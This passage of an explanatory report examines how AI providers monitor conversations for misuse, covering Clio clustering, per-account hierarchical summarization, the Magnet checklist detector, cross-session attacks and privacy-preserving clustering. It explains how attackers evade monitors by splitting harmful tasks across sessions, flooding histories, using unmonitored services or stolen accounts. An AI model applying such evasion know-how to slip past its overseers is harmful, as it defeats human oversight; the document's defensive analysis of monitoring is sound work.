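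An election problem that was harder to foresee arose when France called snap elections in the summer of 2024. Claude's training data ended that April, so it could not give accurate information about the new dates. Anthropic responded by stating the cutoff more clearly in the system prompt and on the screen, though it does not credit Clio with finding the problem.

### How Anthropic noticed later cases

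More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. For many of them, it says little or nothing about what first drew the company's attention. The cases of political influence and conventional weapons are the most informative:

| What led Anthropic to the case | Influence operations | Weapons cases |
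|---|---|---|
| A tip from outside | 2 | 0 |
| Internal detections | 2 | 0 |
| Internal investigations | 5 | 4 |
| Not stated | 0 | 2 |

One tip came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, and concerned propaganda broadcast by a radio station in the Central African Republic. The other came from OpenAI, which had seen earlier offenders return to its own platform. Anthropic followed up on the second tip and found someone using Claude to write batches of exactly 50 political posts for Kenya that were made to look like spontaneous public opinion. The same person used the same template to advertise shops, so an analyst who saw only a cluster of similar marketing requests might well not have investigated further.

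Anthropic attributes none of the cases to Clio or Anthropic Insights. "Internal investigations" could include clustering, so clustering may have helped find some of them. But the best public evidence that clustering led to account removals is still from 2024. Anthropic chose these cases because they were especially notable or novel, so the table cannot show how it usually finds misuse.

Some investigations started from a single conversation instead of a cluster. In May 2026, a safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering the chikungunya virus, including its ability to spread. Investigators then had to work out what the request was part of, and they uncovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform had also used a service with no data retention to hide what its users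 were asking, so those conversations would be unavailable for later clustering.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with possible harmful uses. As in the election watch, staff decided whose activity to examine without having to specify each harm in advance. Anthropic does not say whether it used clustering for this search.

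In other cases, the evidence was outside Claude. An advertising agency used Claude to write articles for about 70 fake news sites. Anthropic detected signs of coordination on September 11, 2025, when the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another. Clio covers only conversations, so an analyst could not have seen from a cluster when the articles were published.

Several operations from 2026 have the features that made the 2024 spam network visible in clusters. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played invented people while the apps told users that everyone was real. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these characters talking with at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and the conversations did not show how the company deceived users or made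 money. A large cluster of similar role-play from connected accounts might have given an analyst a reason to investigate, although Anthropic does not say how it found the company.

Resale is now a familiar problem with its own detection methods. Anthropic looks for account data and irregular activity that suggest a network of resellers, and it can ask users it suspects to verify their identity. In one 2026 case, an apparent single user turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A provider with such methods no longer has to wait for an analyst to notice resale on a cluster map.

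Researchers at other AI companies have also sorted large sets of conversations, but not to find misuse by users. The earlier studies that Tamkin and colleagues cite include two based on real conversations. Microsoft researchers sorted 80,000 Bing Copilot conversations into 25 broad categories to study how people use AI search, and OpenAI researchers identified 66 common uses in 10,000 ChatGPT conversations, then tested for bias in each. OpenAI's 2026 audit of simulated conversations is closer to a search for unanticipated problems, but it was designed to find misbehavior by the model.

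### Questions from outside Anthropic

Anthropic's staff may share blind spots about which questions to ask about the conversations. The 2026 pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR let external researchers choose the questions. Anthropic believes this was the first time external researchers had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

Each group had its own sample of conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied conversations on Claude.ai. METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using conversations from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. METR's sample covered the periods before and after a new model's release so that the researchers could compare them.

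These were research runs with minimum cluster sizes. Anthropic ran the analyses on its own servers and gave the researchers only the clusters and the counts. It could review their work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and anything that might help people break its rules, but had no other say in what they published. It did choose the research groups, partly because it already had relationships with them.

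The Stanford group asked what kinds of work people hand over to AI. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly delegate low-stakes tasks and keep consequential ones, which affect others or are hard to undo, for themselves. The researchers found consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations, most often when people wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted. They often ran into friction, but it tended to help because it pushed them to clarify what they wanted.

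The Oxford group is studying how people feel while they use Claude. In its early results, warmth from Claude correlated with more positive users, refusals and disagreement with users pushing back, and eccentric behavior with more intellectual engagement. The relationships between states such as absorption, frustration and enjoyment also resembled those in a separate study of everyday web browsing. These correlations do not show whether Claude's behavior changed people's moods or the other way round. They also depend on judgments about emotion, which Anthropic had not validated in 2024.

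To measure how much time coding agents save, METR had Claude estimate how long tasks would have taken without AI, then compared those estimates with how long the tasks took using different Claude models. Its preliminary results suggest that newer models save considerably more time than older ones. METR also found that Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. This supports using the estimates to compare tasks, but Claude could still be consistently guessing too high.

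Anthropic writes that its partners pursued research it "would not have thought to design" itself. This describes Stanford and Oxford better than METR, whose proposal was similar to work Anthropic's economists were already doing. The company still found the overlap useful because it let another team examine similar data and reach its own conclusions.

None of these studies was designed to find misuse, but some of their clusters described it, including requests for guidance on prohibited activities. Anthropic shared most of these clusters with the researchers but edited or removed those that described how users had got around its safeguards. Anthropic reports that the affected clusters contained 4.3% of the conversations it reviewed for Stanford, 3.9% for Oxford and 3.0% for METR. These figures include every conversation in an affected cluster, so they do not measure how often people evaded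 the safeguards.

As standard practice, Anthropic passes clusters that describe violations to its Safeguards team, which investigates misuse. The team receives only the aggregated results, so to find out which accounts were involved, it would have to look for the same pattern again in a safety run.

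## Summarizing one account's activity to find cumulative harm

Clustering puts similar conversations together, so it can lose sight of one person who asks for several different things. Imagine an account with these five sessions over two months:

1. The user asks how a power of attorney lets one person manage another person's bank account.
2. The user wants a letter asking a bank to send an 81-year-old man's statements to a new address.
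3. The user wants an advertisement for a quick sale of the man's house.
4. The user asks how to send a large sum of money abroad.
5. The user wants a polite message asking the man's relatives not to call or visit for a month.

Clio would probably put these sessions in five unrelated clusters, among many similar requests from other people. Together, they suggest that somebody is taking an old man's money and keeping his family away. But the user could also be his daughter, who lives abroad and is moving him into her home after an operation. She would have to sell his house, transfer his savings, redirect his mail and give him time to rest.

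A monitor has to read the sessions together to notice either pattern. Anthropic does this with hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes single interactions and then summarizes those summaries. Anthropic first used it to monitor computer use, and by August 2025 was also using it to look for harmful cyber activity.

### From single interactions to a report on the account

Sumers and colleagues describe a process with four parts:

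1. A model summarizes each interaction, meaning one prompt and Claude's reply to it. The summary has a fixed structure that covers what the user intended, what happened in the real world as a result, and details such as the languages used.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one account, and writes a usage summary. This breaks the account's activity down into different types of use and analyzes the possible harms.
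3. The model assigns a harm tier. Its instructions define the tiers and give examples of harmful behavior for each, and the result determines which reports go to a human reviewer. The system can assign tiers to single interactions as well as to whole accounts.
4. The usage summary cites representative interactions, so the reviewer can open them and check whether the model's conclusion is right.

Summarizing each interaction first lets a model then review the account's activity as a whole. An interaction on a computer use task can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots, so without summaries a model could read only one at a time. If an account has 300 interactions of 200,000 tokens each, and each summary is 400 tokens long, the total falls from 60 million tokens to 120,000, which a model can read at once.

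A usage summary of the five sessions above might report that the user is moving an older man's money while limiting his contact with relatives, and cite the second, fourth and fifth sessions. A reviewer who opened the letter to the bank might find that the user mentioned "Dad's new room at our place." That would make the innocent explanation more likely, although a thief could write the same words.

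Anthropic has not published the exact prompt for the summarizing model because people could use it to design attacks on the model. The risk is real because the monitored user wrote much of the text the model reads.

### How this differs from clustering

Both methods begin by summarizing conversations, but they combine the summaries differently:

| | Clustering with Clio | Hierarchical summarization |
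|---|---|---|
| What the system groups | Similar conversations from many accounts | Usually one account's interactions, whatever their subject |
| What it can reveal | Many accounts doing the same thing | One account whose separate tasks add up to something harmful |
| What it can easily miss | One account with varied requests | Many accounts that each do very little |
| How a case reaches a reviewer | An analyst notices a cluster | A model assigns a harm tier |
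| Who sees the results | A wider group of staff for research runs, a small authorized group for safety runs | Only the Safeguards team |

If the click farm from the first section ran through a single account, a usage summary would show thousands of identical clicks. But if it used a thousand accounts with a few clicks each, every summary might look harmless, and only a cluster would reveal the scale.

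Hierarchical summarization offers users less privacy than Clio's research runs, because each report is about an identifiable account. Anthropic therefore applies the same access restrictions to the summaries as to the original conversations.

### The explosive precursors

The model's instructions include a written list of harms, but also require it to flag clearly harmful use that the list does not describe. In one example from Sumers and colleagues, the system flagged attempts to buy components and precursors for explosives (precursors are the chemicals used to make explosives), which the list did not explicitly cover.

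This harm was only partly an unknown unknown. Bomb-making is a well-known danger, and high-yield explosives are among the risks Anthropic assesses before releasing a model. The harm was missing from one monitor's list, and the model could identify it because its existing knowledge included the fact that such purchases can be dangerous.

The open-ended instruction is therefore most useful for harms that a model recognizes immediately. It helps much less when the behavior looks ordinary. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described an agent's copying of an official software fix as routine.

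Sumers and colleagues do not say who tried to buy the precursors. But they report that, apart from known red-teaming, the most harmful behavior they had seen was limited advertising spam on online marketplaces. A genuine attempt to obtain bomb ingredients would surely rank above spam, so the buyers were probably testers or people with a harmless purpose. The example shows that the monitor could flag activity outside its list, but it is weak evidence that the monitor caught a dangerous person.

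### How Anthropic checked the summaries

Members of the Safeguards team compared summaries of single interactions with the original prompts and replies. Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the summaries. The sample included real use and internal red-teaming. Raters judged whether each summary was accurate, meaning free of invented content, and whether it was complete. They could answer "Yes," "Mostly," "Partially" or "No."

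The team counted the top two ratings as good enough for judging harm, which made 96% of the summaries accurate and 98% complete. Sumers and colleagues do not give the sample size, and they describe the sample as diversified, so the rates may differ in ordinary traffic. If the accuracy rate did hold, about 12 of the summaries behind a report on 300 interactions would have significant inaccuracies. Those errors might not matter for an account used the same way every day, but they could matter a great deal if the evidence is in one or two interactions.

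These ratings cover only the first level of summaries, and a model can make further errors when it combines them. Ou and Lapata (2025) warn in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* that repeated merging can amplify invented details. They used Llama 3.1 models to summarize legal documents and novels of more than 100,000 tokens. Their results improved when the model could see relevant passages from the original text while merging, though models had trouble citing the right passages. The study used models that are now old and did not test agent transcripts, but it is a good reason not to apply the 96% figure to the final report.

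Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that usage summaries are harder to check because they contain broader inferences. To address this, they checked the summaries during normal reviews. A reviewer read the usage summary first and, if it suggested a violation, opened the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample is a sensible precaution because a mistaken summary may cite only the interactions that support it.

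The team found the usage summaries "highly reliable" and measured the precision and recall of the harm tiers against the reviewers' judgments, but it did not publish those numbers. Reviewers opened the underlying interactions only when the summary looked suspicious. If a summary left out the harmful part of an account's activity, the reviewer would probably agree that the account was harmless, and the miss would not lower the measured recall.

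### An outside test

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*. They gave AI agents 52 harmful tasks, such as disabling a firewall, on an isolated computer. Other models acted as monitors, judging from the agents' actions whether each task was malicious. The monitors caught 77% of the tasks on average, and did better when the same agents received familiar harmful requests, such as writing a fake news story.

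Computer use is harder to judge partly because single commands carry little context. In one task, an agent had to secretly copy a user's pictures so that somebody could steal them later. A monitor given only the commands classified the task as harmless copying, while one also given the instruction and the agent's reasoning classified it as malicious.

Tian and colleagues then tried Anthropic's method and found that it improved detection by up to 13%. Claude Sonnet 4 benefited more than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which suggests the method may work better as models improve. The researchers still considered the monitors too unreliable to use alone.

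The test measured only part of what Anthropic wants the method to do. Each case was a single task, so the monitor had to combine the steps of one job rather than weeks of unrelated sessions. The score also covered only malicious tasks, so the results include no false-positive rate, and a monitor could have scored 100% by flagging everything.

### What the monitoring found in practice

In the first months of computer use, Anthropic found little serious misuse. According to Sumers and colleagues, Claude regularly refused prohibited tasks, and the marketplace spam was the worst real activity they saw. This could mean that the other safeguards worked, that few people attempted misuse, or that the monitor missed some attempts. The result still helped Anthropic decide where it needed more automated protection.

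Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a more serious case, in which a business sold political influence to clients in several countries. The business ran more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X, and used Claude to decide when each one should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. Liking a post is almost harmless by itself, but these decisions were part of a campaign that engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts.

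In another case, a user asked Claude to improve a tool for collecting data from websites, which is a common programming request. This user was collecting leaked passwords for security cameras, and Anthropic judged the request by the full context of the account's activity. Anthropic credits Clio, hierarchical summarization and its classifiers together for its work on these cases, so we cannot tell which method found which account.

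A 2026 case shows how one session can reveal the purpose of others. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic notes that each request seemed mundane. But the manager also had Claude write briefings for a director, which openly described sending goods through other countries to evade European trade controls. A reviewer who saw the quotes and the briefings together would have little doubt about what the quotes were for. Anthropic does not say whether an account summary included both.

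Users often make no such confession. Two researchers whom Anthropic banned in 2026 for using Claude from unsupported regions were studying venoms and toxins that could lead to either medicines or weapons. Anthropic's biological classifier had let most of the work through by design. Anthropic concluded that in such fields it would also need information about the user's identity and institution. Likewise, even a perfect summary of the daughter's five sessions in our example could not confirm who she was.

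### Keeping a checklist for each user

A usage summary relies on a model to identify how hundreds of short descriptions fit together. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes a more mechanical alternative that keeps a checklist of what each user has obtained.

The researchers first tested whether splitting up a harmful task helps an attacker. They chose two tasks, one a form of online fraud and the other involving a weapon, and broke each into parts that looked harmless. They counted an attack as successful if it obtained at least half of the items they had listed for the task. Across nine models, the attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when all the parts were in one prompt, 26% when they were in successive turns of one conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own session. Splitting made no meaningful difference for two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

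Magnet, their detector, requires experts to list the components of each kind of attack in advance. A model then reads Claude's or another assistant's output from a session and marks which components it contains. The result for session j is a row of ones and zeros, vⱼ, with one position for each component. Magnet combines the rows like this:

V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

Each position in V, the user's inventory, is 1 if at least one session produced that component and 0 otherwise. Magnet flags the user when the inventory contains a chosen share of the components for any one attack.

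Suppose experts had listed five components of financial abuse that matched the five sessions at the start of this section. The inventory would be 10000 after the first session, 11000 after the second and 11110 after the fourth. With a threshold of 80%, Magnet would flag the account then, before the user asked for the message to the relatives. Another ten requests about selling the house would not change the inventory, because that component is already marked.

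Magnet checks only the assistant's output because a user can attach an innocent story to almost any request. This makes it harder to evade, but the daughter's truthful explanation would also be ignored, so she and the thief would have the same inventory. Marks also stay in the inventory permanently, so an account that lasts for years or has several users could collect unrelated components.

### How well the checklist works

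Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately, and the other picked the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history and judged them together.

| Detector | Attacks caught (recall) | Correct flags (precision) | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | 1.8% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% | 4.2% |
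| Magnet | 75.0% | About 95% | 3.6% |

Isak and Dressman do not state Magnet's precision or any of the false-positive rates, but we can work them out. Magnet had a recall of 75.0% and an F1 score of 84.0%. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R), so Magnet's precision was about 95%. Isak and Dressman call the test set balanced, and all their percentages fit a set of 168 attacks and 168 other cases. Magnet would then have caught 126 attacks and wrongly flagged 6 of the other cases, or 3.6%.

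Looking across sessions helped, since the detector that judged them separately would have caught only 75 attacks. Magnet caught only five more attacks than the 20-message method, but its advantage was larger when an attacker flooded the history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, the 20-message method's recall fell from 59% to 43% because the copies crowded out other evidence, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%.

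In real traffic, most of Magnet's flags would still be wrong, for the same reason as in the hate speech example. If 100 of 100,000 accounts belonged to attackers, Magnet would correctly flag 75 of them and wrongly flag about 3,600 other accounts. The actual false-positive rate for ordinary users could be higher or lower, because the estimate is based on only six mistakes and some of the non-attacks were failed attack attempts.

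Magnet also cannot find an attack that no expert has written down, a limitation Isak and Dressman compare to that of signature-based detection in computer security. It helps detect harm spread across sessions, but a provider would still need open-ended summaries or clusters to discover an unfamiliar scheme. Experts could then add the scheme's components to the list.

### More history is not always better

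Giving a model everything a user has done can make detection worse. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) describes a test with 26 attacks, each spread over several sessions. A model that read each session separately caught 14 of them, a model that read the full history caught 13, and together they caught 19. The full-history model missed six attacks that were visible in a single session, apparently because the rest of the material diluted the evidence. It therefore makes sense for providers that monitor whole accounts to keep checking individual sessions too.

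OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT uses them to respond more carefully in later conversations, for instance by withholding details from someone who recently talked about hurting another person. The notes currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time.

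In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. In difficult test cases that spanned several conversations, the notes and related training improved the rate of safe responses by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note could lead ChatGPT to treat a harmless request as suspicious. But the result is usually an overcautious answer, which is much less serious than losing an account.

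All these methods need some record of earlier sessions, and they work best when those sessions share an account. Isak and Dressman assume that the attacker uses only one account. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) instead clustered activity across accounts as it arrived. Their method caught 65.8% of simulated cyberattacks at a false-positive rate of 1.47%, compared with 55% for a monitor that judged each transcript alone.

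## What clustering fails to detect

Clustering finds misuse that repeats. The 2024 spam network stood out on Clio's map because many accounts sent nearly the same request. A harm that occurs only a few times may leave no visible pattern, however serious it is. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse."

### Being sampled and being noticed

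Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations and runs Clio on a random 5% of them. In 200 of the 10 million, people use the assistant for a harm that nobody anticipated. About 10 of those 200 will enter the sample, and the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99997

The sample will almost certainly contain the harm, but the analyst reads cluster names instead of the sample itself. A model writes each name from 50 randomly chosen summaries in the cluster. If the 10 harmful conversations fall in a cluster of 1,000, there is about a 60% chance (roughly 0.95¹⁰) that the 50 summaries include none of them.

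| | 200 harmful conversations | 1 harmful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average number in the sample | 10 | 0.05 |
| Chance that the sample contains at least one | Over 99.99% | 5% |
| Chance that the 50 summaries include at least one | About 40% | 0.25% |

Even if the 50 summaries include a harmful one, it probably won't affect the cluster's name. Under Clio's published prompt, the name should reflect most of the summaries, "rather than reflecting only one or two." That is reasonable, because a name based on two odd conversations would misdescribe the other 48. But in our example, the chance that the 50 include three or more harmful summaries is only about 1%.

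The same thing can happen higher in the hierarchy. A small harmful cluster, even if accurately named, can end up under a broad, harmless-sounding category that the analyst never opens.

Concern scores help only partly. If the model rates the 10 harmful conversations 5 and the other 990 conversations 1, the cluster's average is 1.04. When Tamkin and colleagues plotted clusters by average concern score, they left out those below 1.75 to keep the chart readable. An analyst could instead list every conversation rated 4 or 5, but that works only if the model can detect the harm in a single conversation.

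An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that one conversation leaves little trace in cluster summaries. They ran their simplified version of Clio 200 times on about 100 artificial conversations, and included one sensitive medical conversation in half of the runs. An automated detector then used the cluster summaries to judge whether that conversation had been present. It scored 0.58, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The experiment was meant to test privacy, and its detector was crude, so a better one might do well. But the detector was checking for a known conversation, which an analyst searching for an unanticipated harm cannot do.

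### What would improve the odds

The provider could analyze all 10 million conversations. At Clio's 2024 prices, this would cost between $5,000 and $8,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. If clusters still held 1,000 conversations each, all 200 harmful ones might fall in the same cluster, and about 10 of the 50 summaries would describe the harm. But the analyst would have to read 10,000 cluster names instead of 500, which at ten seconds each would take about 28 hours instead of less than an hour and a half.

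Dividing the original sample into more clusters has a similar drawback. With 100 conversations per cluster, the 10 harmful ones could make up a tenth of their cluster, and the model would receive about five of them. But k-means might scatter them across several clusters, where they would again be a small minority. Ordinary topics would split too, so the analyst would have to read many cluster names that mean nearly the same thing.

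A narrow screener can concentrate the harm much more. Suppose the 200 conversations all concern a topic that accounts for 1% of traffic. If the provider screens all 10 million conversations for that topic, 100,000 remain, and the harmful share rises from 0.002% to 0.2%. The 200 conversations could then fill two clusters of 100. The screening would cost about $3,000 at 2024 prices.

The provider has to choose the right topic, though, because the analysis will miss any harm outside it. Screening mistakes also matter more, since a screener that wrongly rejects 10% of relevant conversations would remove about 20 of the 200 harmful ones before clustering begins.

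Outlier detection is a more direct way to find rare conversations. K-means puts every conversation in the cluster with the nearest center, even if it has little in common with the rest of that cluster, so a provider could list the conversations farthest from their nearest center. In a sample of 500,000, the farthest 1% would be 5,000 conversations. Even if all 10 harmful ones were on the list, reviewers would have to read 500 conversations for each harmful one they found, and most of the others would be private conversations about harmless but unusual subjects.

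Harmful conversations may not be outliers. A dangerous chemistry question can lie close to thousands of homework questions. Tamkin and colleagues tried HDBSCAN, which can leave outliers out of every cluster, but they used it only to build the hierarchy and found that it gave worse results than their own method.

A classifier that checks every conversation, like the one that blocked the chikungunya request in 2026, is therefore better than clustering at catching a single serious incident. It works for harms the provider has specified, but a harm that is rare, unanticipated and hard to recognize can get past both the classifier and the clusters.

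### What the text does not show

More data does not help clustering detect a harmful conversation that reads exactly like a harmless one. For example, a user might want a friendly message asking a school what time a child's class finishes on Friday. The user could be a grandparent collecting the child or a parent whom a court has barred from contact. If both type the same words, no summary or embedding can separate them.

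The model can also miss things a well-informed person would notice. Tamkin and colleagues mention slang, sarcasm and recent news. For instance, if a manufacturer recalled a heater last week, the model may not flag a request for an advertisement to sell 300 of them.

Clustering also misses what happens after a conversation. If ten users each request a fundraising letter for the same fake charity, and one of them mails it to 100,000 people, Clio would find ten similar conversations but no sign of the mailing. Cluster size is therefore a poor measure of the harm involved.

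Clustering can also miss harms involving images. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Google's Gemini. To protect privacy, the researchers analyzed only what users asked for, not the images themselves. In the clusters about social media trends, nearly 80% of conversations involved people. A request to change someone's clothes or background rarely states whether the person in the photograph agreed to it, so clustering these requests could not show how many people had not agreed.

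### Traffic that the provider cannot analyze

The 2024 Clio runs could not include conversations from customers with zero data retention agreements. If 40 of 200 harmful conversations came from such customers, even analyzing all the remaining traffic would miss those 40.

Someone untrustworthy may be using the account of one of these customers, even if the customer is trustworthy. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some attempted misuse has involved credentials stolen from business customers, which is hard to detect without monitoring the traffic. Others may deliberately seek out such services, as the life sciences platform behind the chikungunya request did.

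Anthropic changed its approach to data retention several times in 2026. From June 9, it kept prompts and outputs for 30 days when customers used its Mythos-class models, a group of highly capable models that includes Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that this covered customers with zero-retention agreements, while the terms for other models stayed the same. In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which instead stores the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Eligible customers would have zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready.

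*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the system entered public beta in November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes the change as allowing enterprise customers to keep prompts and responses on their own servers. This could make more traffic available for monitoring, but storing the data separately may make clustering harder. If a scheme used stolen accounts at 20 companies, each company's data might contain only a few relevant conversations, and the pattern would be visible only if the monitoring could compare results across companies.

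A provider also cannot cluster conversations on a competitor's service or on a model somebody runs at home. Tamkin and colleagues warn that they may miss misuse that a user spreads subtly across requests to different models.

### The trade between privacy and detail

A minimum cluster size protects privacy by removing small clusters from the results, since rare conversations are the most likely to identify somebody. Anthropic describes its own threshold as a way to avoid exposing "low-frequency topics," which might be specific to individuals. An unfamiliar harm may also be a low-frequency topic, in which case the threshold could remove it from the results.

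*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured this trade-off on 3,000 artificial conversations, many of which contained planted strings such as invented email addresses. When cluster summaries quoted example conversations, planted strings appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Mehta then set a minimum of 25 conversations per cluster and automatically removed text that looked like personal information. This stopped the leaks but also cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32.

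The 32 remaining clusters still contained about 93% of the planted strings, so the 22 missing clusters were probably very small. The minimum size seems to have removed two-fifths of the clusters but little of the traffic. That would hardly matter for studying common uses, but it would matter a great deal for finding rare ones.

Other privacy measures remove detail within clusters. Clio's published summarization prompt forbids proper nouns, so a thousand messages attacking one person could look much like a thousand messages attacking different people. Clio also does not support analysis by geography, which could hide a scheme aimed at a single country.

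Minimum sizes do not guarantee privacy, either. In the attack that Annamalai and colleagues tested, the attacker added enough fake conversations for the victim's cluster to reach the minimum. This is one reason some researchers favor differential privacy, whose guarantee has this form:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here x and x′ are two sets of conversations that differ by one conversation, M is the system that analyzes them, and E is any set of possible results. The privacy budget, ε, limits how much that one conversation can change the probability of those results, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The term δ allows a small additional change.

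Urania, the system that Liu and colleagues developed at Google, provides this guarantee in four steps:

1. It adds random noise when choosing the cluster centers.
2. It adds noise to each cluster's size and skips the cluster if the result is below a threshold.
3. A model chooses up to five keywords for each of a sample of conversations in the cluster, from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common keywords.
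4. A model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone.

The guarantee holds even if a model ignores its instructions to leave out private information. But it covers one conversation at a time, so for a person with 50 conversations, ε is 50 times as large. Liu and colleagues leave protection for a user's whole history to future research.

The fixed keywords can make the results much less precise. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the ordinary Clio-style system put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication," while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology." The researchers suggest that "Russian" may have been missing from the keyword list. An unfamiliar harm could go undescribed in the same way.

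Adding noise for privacy causes further losses. Without noise, Urania's clusters matched 91% of the topics in the ordinary results. With noise, they matched 72% at the loosest privacy setting and 46% at the next loosest, although the number of clusters fell by only 11% between the two. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy clustering may systematically exclude certain kinds of conversation, but they could not tell which. Even at the strictest setting, the parts of the privacy budget add up to an ε of about 5, which allows one conversation to make a result up to 148 times as likely.

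A much stricter guarantee is possible when the groups are large. Tucker-Ray and colleagues used Urania on the Gemini conversations with a total ε of at most 0.04 and still described about 800 clusters, covering common uses such as logo design and floor plans. The researchers left out clusters with fewer than 50 conversations and conversations that fit none of their categories. Both choices suited a comparison of common uses, but they removed the conversations where an unexpected use would be most likely to appear.

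The formula shows why a strict guarantee prevents the discovery of rare harms. Suppose a system with ε = 0.04 and δ = 0 raises a false alarm about some harm in 1% of runs. Adding one harmful conversation can increase that rate to at most 1.04%, and adding ten can increase it to at most about 1.5%. Better models cannot change this, because the limit that protects a private conversation also applies to a harmful one.

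In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested how much information about a set of artificial conversations survives in a system's published results. They had an AI agent answer questions about the conversations using only those results. With Urania's results and ε = 1, 65% of the statements in the agent's answers to broad questions were correct, but the answers covered only 18% of the findings they should have included. The test favored the researchers' own system, SHIP, which they designed to answer questions chosen in advance, while Urania is meant for more open exploration.

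SHIP sorts conversations into categories and publishes a category only if its noisy count exceeds a threshold:

τ = 1 + σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) is the number of standard deviations that the noise exceeds with probability δ. If σ = 20 and δ is one in a million, the threshold is about 96. A category of 200 conversations would almost always pass, while a category of 10 would pass about once in 100,000 runs.

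SHIP prompts a model to suggest missing categories from its general knowledge. This improves coverage, but only of categories the model can generate, so it may not help with unknown unknowns. SHIP also performed poorly on conversations that moved through many topics, because each long sequence of topics was too rare to pass the threshold even when the individual topics were common.

Anthropic's safety runs avoid some of these losses, but hardly anyone outside the small authorized group can check what it found or missed. Privacy protections remove most rare activity from results before outside researchers see them.

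### Why a clean result does not prove absence

If analysts find nothing suspicious, the harm may still be there. We can estimate how much a clean result rules out. Suppose the sample is 5% of traffic and analysts notice each harmful conversation in the sample with probability d. If there are n harmful conversations in all the traffic, the chance of noticing none is:

(1 − 0.05d)ⁿ

With perfect detection (d = 1), this chance falls below 5% only when n is at least 59. A clean result from a sample of 10 million conversations would then be good evidence that there were fewer than about 60 harmful ones. If d is 10%, the figure rises to about 600, and if d is 1%, to about 6,000. The formula assumes that analysts notice each conversation independently. In practice, they are more likely to notice a whole cluster or none of it, which makes a clean result even weaker evidence.

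Published tests of Clio do not measure how often analysts using it would find rare harms. Its 84% accuracy figure comes from artificial conversations that averaged about 1,080 per harmful category, so every category was common. A more relevant test would hide ten artificial conversations about an unfamiliar harm among 500,000 ordinary ones and measure how often analysts found them.

Anthropic keeps the number of clusters secret to avoid helping people hide coordinated abuse. That is a good reason, but it means outsiders cannot calculate how sensitive Clio is. An independent evaluator with confidential access could use hidden conversations to test whether Clio performs acceptably, without publishing the number.

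## Why a flagged cluster does not justify automatic penalties

Clustering can also lead a provider to suspect people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a model marks a cluster of 100 accounts as a probable spam network. The provider could automatically ban all 100 within seconds, or it could treat the cluster as a lead and investigate first, which is Anthropic's published rule.

### Anthropic's rule

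In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues wrote that Anthropic does "not currently take automated enforcement actions solely based on Clio clusters." Automated enforcement means that software bans, restricts or otherwise penalizes an account without a person deciding to do so.

Tamkin and colleagues treat Clio's clusters as leads that need further checks, because Clio can make mistakes when it summarizes, groups and names conversations. They also acknowledge that Clio cannot determine for certain what a user intended. If flagged clusters triggered bans, some people who had broken no rule would lose their accounts.

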